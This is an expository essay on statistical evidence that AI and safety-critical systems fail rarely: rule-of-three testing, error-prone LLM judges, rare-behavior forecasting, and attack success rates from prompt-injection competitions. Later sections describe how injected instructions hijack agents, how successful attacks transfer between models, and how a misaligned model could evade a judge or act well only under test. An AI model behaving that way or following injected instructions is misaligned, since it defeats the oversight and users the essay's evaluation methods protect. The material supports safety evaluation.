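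2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
3. Therefore p is about 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) includes tables for engineers based on these two bounds.

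| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence | Clean trials for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million at 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3 million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million trials, and if two fail, they need about 6.3 million.

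A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million. A developer whose system fails the test may be tempted to make a small change and try again. If the changes leave the true rate at one in a million, the system still has a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A standard should therefore require developers to report every attempt.

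### Life-critical software

The rule is hard to apply when trials are slow. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for systems such as flight controls. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours to failure. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also be weak evidence of the failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion per mission, testers would need 30 billion hours without a failure.

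Engineers had hoped to avoid long testing by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed, but each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before and takes longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. For five other programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

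Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. The system would then fail only if at least two versions failed on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as 1 percent per hour.

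They argue that no feasible test can establish this independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the actual versions might do so once in ten million. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent, even though joint failures were a thousand times more common than independence implies. Ruling out that possibility would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson also found evidence against independence at higher failure rates. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have.

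The same problem arises when a developer uses a second AI model to check the first. Suppose the first model takes a bad action once in 100,000 responses and the checker misses one bad action in 1,000. If the misses are independent of how the first model fails, one response in 100 million is both bad and undetected. To confirm the checker's miss rate on the first model's real failures, testers would need about 3,000 of those failures, all of them caught. To collect that many, they would have to generate about 300 million responses, the same as the number of clean trials they would need to test the two models together.

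Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the limits of software testing in another 1993 paper. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers for the conclusion that statistical evidence alone is rarely enough, and say that assessors usually also need to know how the software is built.

A Bayesian calculation shows that a long run without failures is weak evidence that a much longer run will follow. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m trials will also have no failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one-half when m equals n. After a million trials without a failure, the system therefore has about a 50 percent chance of completing another million without one, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of completing a billion. To be more optimistic after the same test, the assessor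 would have to start with some other reason to trust the system.

### Self-driving cars

In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

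Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20 percent. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Less serious harms are easier to study because they happen more often. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, since the cars might avoid most minor collisions and still make an occasional fatal mistake.

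In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) quoted a message in which Strigini endorsed RAND's conclusion. Strigini noted that the argument assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that accident-free driving is the only evidence. Other evidence can shorten the time needed to demonstrate a low failure rate, but someone then has to justify relying on it.

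### Cheap trials and changing inputs

Developers can avoid much of the long testing time when the system is a language model. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. A flight computer processes a new input several times a second, so an hour of flight contains tens of thousands of chances to fail. A chatbot answers one request at a time, and a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel.

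The table assumes ten copies of a flight computer, 10,000 copies of a chatbot that takes five seconds to answer, and 10,000 copies of an agent that takes 15 hours to finish a task, which is about as long as the median run in AISI's network test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Failure rate to demonstrate at 95 percent confidence | Flight computer, per hour | Chatbot, per response | Agent, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
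| One in 1,000 | 13 days | 5 seconds | 15 hours |
| One in a million | 34 years | 25 minutes | 6 months |
| One in a billion | 34,000 years | 17 days | 510 years |

Cost also rises in proportion to the number of trials. At one cent per response, 3 million chatbot trials would cost $30,000 and 3 billion would cost $30 million. If each agent task used 73 million tokens, as those runs did, 3 million tasks would use about 219 trillion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, supporting a claim of even a one-in-a-million failure rate would cost $219 million.

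These calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a system's future inputs must have the same distribution as those in its record: "Not merely similar; but identical." They describe programs that stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. A supplier's records may contain no examples of this, because ordinary customers never use the mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail repeatedly despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the software soon stopped working as intended.

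A general-purpose chatbot can't receive the same inputs in use as in testing, because people ask about new events and products, and they change what they ask as models improve. Even a small change can undermine a low failure rate. Suppose a chatbot passes 3 million trials without a failure, and people then start making a kind of request that the test didn't include. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind and the chatbot handles 1 percent of them badly, these requests alone produce one failure per million requests, which is the entire limit.

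Repeating the same inputs doesn't solve this. A developer could reach 3 million trials by giving a model 1,000 requests 3,000 times each. The trials would give a good estimate of the failure rate on those 1,000 requests, but they would include only 1,000 independent samples of what users might ask. If none of the requests ever produced a failure, then by the rule of three, dangerous requests could still make up as much as 0.3 percent of all traffic.

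### When the judge errs more often than the model

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure be detected, with no false alarms. Nobody can read millions of responses, so developers usually have another language model judge them, and these judges make mistakes.

Suppose a model takes a bad action once in a million responses, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. A million responses would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. The apparent failure rate would be about one in 1,000, a thousand times the true rate, and even a model that never failed would appear to fail about that often.

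Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much. Their number would vary by about 32 by chance from one test of a million responses to the next, so testers couldn't detect a difference of one real failure. They would need about a billion responses to bring the standard error down to one in a million. They would also have to know the judge's false-alarm rate equally precisely, which would take about another billion responses already known to be harmless.

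Having people check only the responses the judge flags is more practical. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,001 flagged responses would take about 83 hours. But a test for a failure rate of one in a billion would produce at least a million false alarms, which would take one person more than 40 years to review. A second judge could screen the flagged responses first, but it may flag the same harmless answers and may also miss the real failure.

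Missed failures are worse, because nobody reviews a response the judge has passed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, testers need 6 million trials instead of 3 million to support a claim of one in a million. To make this correction, they have to measure the share it catches on real failures. At a rate of one in a million, collecting 100 failures would take about 100 million responses and a reliable way to find the failures among them. Testers could instead provoke failures deliberately, but the judge may detect those more easily than failures that occur in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could also behave harmfully in ways that evade the judge.

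### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether each response was bad throws away useful information. Two queries may both produce harmless answers, although one has a one-in-100 chance of producing a harmful one and the other practically none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that their tests are too small to show. They call the chance that one fixed query produces the bad behavior its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

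1. Collect a sample of queries from the distribution that the model will face after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
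5. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

If extreme value theory applies, the unusual score makes the top of the distribution follow a straight line. This branch of statistics shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values in a sample tends toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

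Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as the queries became ten times rarer. If that trend continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will have at least 10⁻¹. Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would probably produce no failures. Yet under that trend the overall failure rate would be about six in a million, with nearly all failures coming from the riskiest 0.1 percent of queries.

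Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used an automated generator to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 substances, then tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

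Across all settings tested for this kind of forecast, including some with only 100 test queries, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

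The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and some errors were much larger. If 72 percent of the same forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Because each forecast depends on only ten queries, one unusual query can change the slope of the fitted line. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which a forecast would need before it could count as evidence that a system meets a standard's limit.

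Most of these tests also used the probability that the model would produce one specific text as a stand-in for harm, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a relevant keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

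The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and note that adversaries may adapt to the model and that ordinary users may find new uses for it. They tested the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Predicting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test set, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

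### Borrowing failures from an unsafe copy

Estimating a query's elicitation probability takes a lot of computation when that probability is small. Angell and colleagues had to sample 10,000 answers per query to find the rare harmful answers described earlier. They then developed a method that needs less computation, based on importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events.

They copy the model and alter the copy's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it is more likely to give harmful answers. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would give a harmful answer.

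Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the copy does so once in ten. In 500 answers from the original, testers would have a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing harmful. In 500 from the copy, they would see about 50 harmful answers. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. In practice this ratio, the answer's weight, varies between answers, and a few large weights can make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore choose a copy that stays fairly close to the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

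The method works well only if the copy's failures resemble the original's. If the original occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most leading commercial models. The method reduces the number of samples needed but does not correct the judge's errors.

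Angell and colleagues also found that innocent changes of wording can greatly change the estimated rate of harmful responses. They had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to get around the safeguards. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully five times in a trillion, but for the riskiest rewording the estimate was 1.5 times in 1,000, or 300 million times as high. The lower number is hard to trust, because the researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples. Still, the rewordings with the highest estimates took fewer ordinary samples to produce a harmful answer, so the differences weren't just noise.

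A developer therefore can't establish that a model handles a topic safely by testing one phrasing of it. A better test would sample many phrasings and estimate the risk across all of them. Angell and colleagues tried this by using 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. The prediction task was fairly easy, though, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split would have put versions of most requests in both.

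### Estimating risk from a network's internals

Each of these methods needs examples of queries that could cause a failure, or at least come close enough to extrapolate from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical approaches to alignment, hopes to estimate the risk of failure without finding an input that causes one. Such a method might detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, if the network's internals showed that it could act otherwise.

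Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are all unusually strong. If each feature is that strong in one input out of 100, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are that strong at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers could estimate how often each feature is that strong from a few thousand inputs, although they could never observe the catastrophe itself.

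Multiplying the probabilities has the same weakness that Butler and Finelli found in separately written programs. If one unusual kind of request made up a millionth of the traffic and strengthened all 20 features together, the true probability would be at least one in a million instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers would need to understand the network well enough to notice this connection between the features.

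One of ARC's proposals approximately tracks such connections. It describes the expected inputs by their averages and by how they vary together, then calculates how each layer of the network changes those quantities. The description after the last layer is used to calculate the probability of the catastrophic result. The simplest version approximates the activations at every layer with a multidimensional bell curve, but estimating a very low failure rate depends on accuracy in the tails. ARC acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

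Progress since then has been on very small problems. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both contributed to ARC's proposal, defined a test case: estimating how often random inputs make a model choose one particular token as its next output. One of their methods splits each observed activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. From 10,000 observations, it can create 100 million combinations and count how many would produce the token. But the method treats the two parts as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Methods that searched for actual inputs that produce the token often found none and estimated a probability of zero.

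Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of the rare event in stages. Their method starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten activations passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. The copies have to stay realistic, so the method relies on a statistical model of typical activations, and errors in that model cause errors in the estimate.

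The tests covered events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with one, two or four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the recombination method on two of the models and about the same on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. For a safety limit, a method that predictably overestimates the risk may be preferable to a more accurate one that sometimes underestimates it.

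This is still far from certifying a deployed model. Large models have dozens of layers, and a dangerous answer consists of many tokens that someone has to recognize as dangerous. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts other techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry, but as Angell and colleagues note, its experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, not how often a model caused harm.

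### Evidence after release

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of choosing realistic test inputs, and it can supply far more trials. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would receive 3 billion in about 29 hours, while a bank's assistant that receives a million a day would need more than eight years.

The bank would rarely get that long, because each new version of the model starts a new record. If it updated the assistant every month, it would have about 30 million responses from each version. With no failures among them, that would be enough to support a claim of one failure in ten million. The bank could carry over evidence from earlier versions only by arguing that the update hadn't created new faults. A large service can gather enough evidence within a single version, but the way people use it may change in the meantime.

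Monitoring still depends on recognizing failures. A judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would flag 2.5 million harmless ChatGPT responses a day. Reviewers could check a random sample of all the judge's flags to estimate how many were real failures. To look for failures the judge missed, they would also have to read responses it passed. If they read 3,000 of these and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed failures could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 1,000 responses, or 2.5 million a day. User complaints may reveal some of these failures, but people may not notice a wrong dose or a leaked record, and bystanders may not know that an AI system was involved.

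Because reviewers can miss failures, monitoring is better at showing that a system exceeds its limit than at showing that it doesn't. If ChatGPT's limit were one failure in a million and reviewers confirmed 5,000 in a day, the service would clearly be over the limit, however many others they had missed. If they confirmed only 500, the service might be within the limit, or they might have missed thousands.

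Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities (each request's chance of producing a harmful answer) as well as failures. Suppose the riskiest request on the first day has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the trend suggests that within a month someone will send a request with a one-in-ten chance. The developer could restrict or retrain the model before anyone received the harmful answer. The developer could also use the new queries to check whether the original forecast was still accurate and whether the inputs had changed since the tests.

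A gradual release limits the harm if the tests were wrong. After 3 million clean trials, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the next 3 million similar uses will produce at most three failures on average. If those are also clean, the record covers 6 million uses, and the developer can double the total again with the same bound. Reaching ChatGPT's daily volume from 3 million uses would take about ten doublings. Three failures may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a wrong refund, but when a single failure could kill many people, the developer needs strong evidence before the first stage, because the first failure that monitoring detects may be the one that kills them.

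## When an adversary chooses the inputs

A clean test record predicts future failures only if nobody is trying to cause them. Someone who gains from a failure doesn't send a random sample of requests. This leads to an argument against relying on a tolerated failure rate:

1. A failure rate is an average over an input distribution.
2. An adversary who gains from failures will look for the inputs that cause them, and send those.
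3. Inputs under attack therefore have a different distribution from ordinary ones.
4. So a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't predict the failure rate under attack.

The conclusion follows as long as the adversary can find such inputs and get them to the system. The ordinary rate is still correct for ordinary users, but even rare attacks can cause most of the failures. Suppose a bank's assistant receives a million ordinary prompts a day and fails on one of them. Attackers send another 500 prompts, and 2 percent of these succeed. Attacks make up 0.05 percent of the traffic but cause ten of the day's eleven failures. Those ten are probably also the worst, because the attackers choose which kind of failure to aim for.

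### The average and the worst case

As before, D(x) is input x's share of traffic, and q(x) is its chance of producing a bad action.

| Average failure rate | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| The sum of D(x) × q(x) over all inputs x | The largest q(x) among all inputs x that an adversary could send |

A low average failure rate puts almost no limit on the worst case, because the worst case doesn't depend on how often each input is sent. If the average is one in a million, an input that makes up a millionth of the traffic could cause a failure every time. An input that ordinary users never send doesn't affect the average at all.

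Real attackers fall between the two formulas. They do much better than chance but can't try every input, so their success depends on how many attempts they get and what they learn from each one.

### Persistence

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an over 99 percent chance in 500. A lower rate delays the attacker but may not deter them much. At one in a million, an attacker needs about 693,000 attempts for a 50 percent chance, which would cost about $7,000 at one cent each.

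In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two rates would have been 38 percent and 99 percent.

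A mix of easy and hard targets could explain the difference. Suppose the model resists every attempt in 37 percent of situations, and each attempt in the other situations has a 7.5 percent chance of success. An attacker would then succeed 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 34 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. These rates almost exactly match the benchmark results. But other mixes might fit too, and the data don't show whether the hard targets would withstand 1,000 attempts or a more skilled attacker.

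### After the first success

Dependence between attempts can also help attackers. The first success may take a long search, but other people can copy it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But when the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

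If 1,000 criminals each attack a system once, with a 0.5 percent chance of success, five succeed on average. If one of the five then publishes an attack that works half the time, and the others try it, about 500 succeed. This is a common-cause failure, and it cannot be predicted from the success rate per attempt before publication. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

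Copying also makes the number of known attacks a poor measure of how well developers have tested a defense. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the copy trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording the same few attacks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

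### Published attack success rates

An attack success rate means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker made and how well the attacker could adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants attacked agents in 44 scenarios. Some developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, their safety reports on new models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's independent comparison of several developers' models.

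| Source | Target | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | 22 models | 1.8 million in total | Yes, participants saw the responses | 3.4 percent of attempts; every model failed on every targeted behavior |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12,000 in total | Yes, participants saw the responses | 0.5 percent of attempts; 13 of 37 behaviors |
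| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19,600 in total | Yes, participants saw the responses | 8.5 percent of attempts; all 37 behaviors |
| Anthropic | Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios, but using earlier models | 0.56 percent of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Opus 5, computer use, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | Yes, directly to the test cases | 0.54 percent of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
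| Anthropic | Opus 5, web browsing, strongest safeguards | 10 per scenario | Yes, as Anthropic describes the test | No attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios |
| iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 15 different attacks | 2.3 percent within 15 attacks |
| iAfrica | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 15 different attacks | 94.3 percent within 15 attacks |

The Opus 5 results are for the version that reasons at length before acting. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time.

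Results can also vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 percent.

The zero for web browsing is impressive, especially since OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes. But by the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a success are still compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. That bound applies only to attackers like those in the test, with ten attempts each. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier defenses whose reported attack success rates were zero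 until attackers adapted to them.

Other features of these tests make the rates higher than they would be in everyday use. Participants in the 2026 competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But the attacker in Anthropic's coding test had practiced on earlier models, so someone who practiced on Opus 5 itself might do better.

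### The dispute over terrorism risk

Security analysts had a similar argument before AI agents existed. The US Department of Homeland Security had adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method developed for nuclear reactors, to study terrorism. One version calculates expected damage by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They considered expected damage a useful first indicator of risk, and saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of an earthquake or equipment failure, since both depend on what the analyst knows.

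Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who knows the ranking may avoid the top two because he expects strong defenses, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so his knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. Another terrorist, unsure what will work, may choose whichever attack the experts rank first, which would make any ranking correct, even a random one.

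Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker learns nothing more, he will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may first find out which plans would work.

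| Expected deaths | Attacker does no research | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. Here that defense is light protection against both plans, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. The drawback is 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker does no research.

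Past success rates can mislead defenders too. In another example, type A attacks have succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B attacks only 11 percent, yet B succeeded about twice as often as A among elite attackers and among ordinary ones. A's overall rate is higher only because elite attackers mostly used A. If the defender strengthened defenses against A and attackers switched to B, more attacks would succeed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by fixing whichever attack has the highest success rate in its logs.

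These examples show that a defender can't treat an attacker's choice like a random equipment failure. They don't show that probabilities are useless, since every figure in the table is an expected value. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could model what the attacker might learn, but object to assigning a probability without that modeling. The examples are also hypothetical, so they show that the method can fail but not how often.

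Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that he hadn't addressed their technical points. Ezell's side also suggested that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox say this may be worse than useless when terrorists know things that the analysts don't.

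Ezell and colleagues still have a point, because a defender with a limited budget has to compare threats somehow. An AI developer can likewise use attack success rates as estimates for a particular attacker and defense, but it can't assume that a rate will stay the same after it changes the defense or publishes the result.

### Limits on attempts, cost and damage

A standard can set a maximum attack success rate for a stated attacker budget instead of using an average over ordinary inputs. For example, it might require that an attacker with 200 attempts, who can revise after seeing each response, succeeds in at most 1 percent of scenarios. The budget should also specify the attacker's skill, time and access to the system.

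The number of attempts an attacker gets can change which system looks safer. In Anthropic's computer-use tests without added safeguards, 7.14 percent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded when the model used extended thinking, and 6.21 percent when it didn't. But attacks succeeded at least once in seven of 14 scenarios with extended thinking and in nine without it. The model therefore looks safer without extended thinking if the attacker gets one attempt, and safer with it if the attacker gets 200, though a difference of two scenarios could be chance.

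A standard could instead require that a first success take a minimum amount of money or time, which can be compared with what the attacker would gain. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. An attacker who pays 10 cents per attempt and would gain $5,000 from a success loses money on average only if p is below one in 50,000.

Detection can make attacks harder with much less effort than improving the model would take. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a separate 10 percent chance of getting the attacker banned for good, the chance of ever succeeding is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. Bans work less well if attackers can open new accounts, and not at all if they can practice on their own copy of the model.

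The 2025 competition comes close to measuring how much effort attackers need. Its organizers selected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models violated their policies on nearly all the behaviors within 10 to 100 queries. But those attacks had already worked on some model, so the result reflects the effort of reusing a known attack more than that of discovering one. If the first success costs $20,000 and 5,000 people then copy it for $1 each, the average cost per success is about $5. A standard based on cost therefore also needs a limit on how long the developer takes to block a known attack.

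A worst-case standard would limit q(x) for every input an adversary could send. Testing can't establish this for a general-purpose model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. But a developer can sometimes guarantee a limit on the damage without examining the inputs. If ordinary software outside the model's control blocks every payment above $100, no prompt can get the agent to make a $1,000 payment unless the software has a flaw. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs like this that restrict what agents can do and prevent untrusted material from controlling them. Such limits make an agent less useful, so they are easiest to justify for the most severe harms. For lesser harms, a maximum rate at a stated budget is more practical.

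### Learning to avoid catastrophes

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a way to train AI systems for the worst case. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Standard machine learning can reliably avoid such events only under strong statistical assumptions, such as that future inputs will resemble past ones.

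Christiano replaced these assumptions with an oracle, a judge that can recognize a catastrophe in a record of what the system observed and did. The oracle should flag a record only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. It can judge invented situations as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system acts in the world. There is no time to consult the oracle during real use.

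With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer could repeat the following steps before each period of real use:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and record what it does.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, add that record to the training data with a penalty, and return to step 1.
3. If the oracle finds none, let the system act in the real world.

If the system learns competently, this process eventually produces a system that avoids catastrophe in every environment, including those an attacker would choose. Christiano conceded that the first step is the big problem, because the number of environments grows exponentially. He suggested instead training a second AI system to search for catastrophes, and releasing the original system only after the second had failed to find one many times in a row. He thought this approach had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own.

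The search brings back the problem of unrepresentative tests. Even if the second system fails 3,000 times in a row, that is weak evidence that a human attacker with a better idea would fail too. The developer has to assume that the artificial adversary is at least as good at finding catastrophes as anyone the tested system will encounter.

The oracle is also hard to build. A powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano proposed using as the oracle a team of people and AI systems that would together be more competent than the system in training. His method also assumes that some way of behaving always avoids catastrophe. A reader pointed out that this can't be true if the oracle judges only outcomes, because an environment could produce a disaster whatever the system did. The oracle would have to judge whether the decision was reasonable given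 what the system knew.

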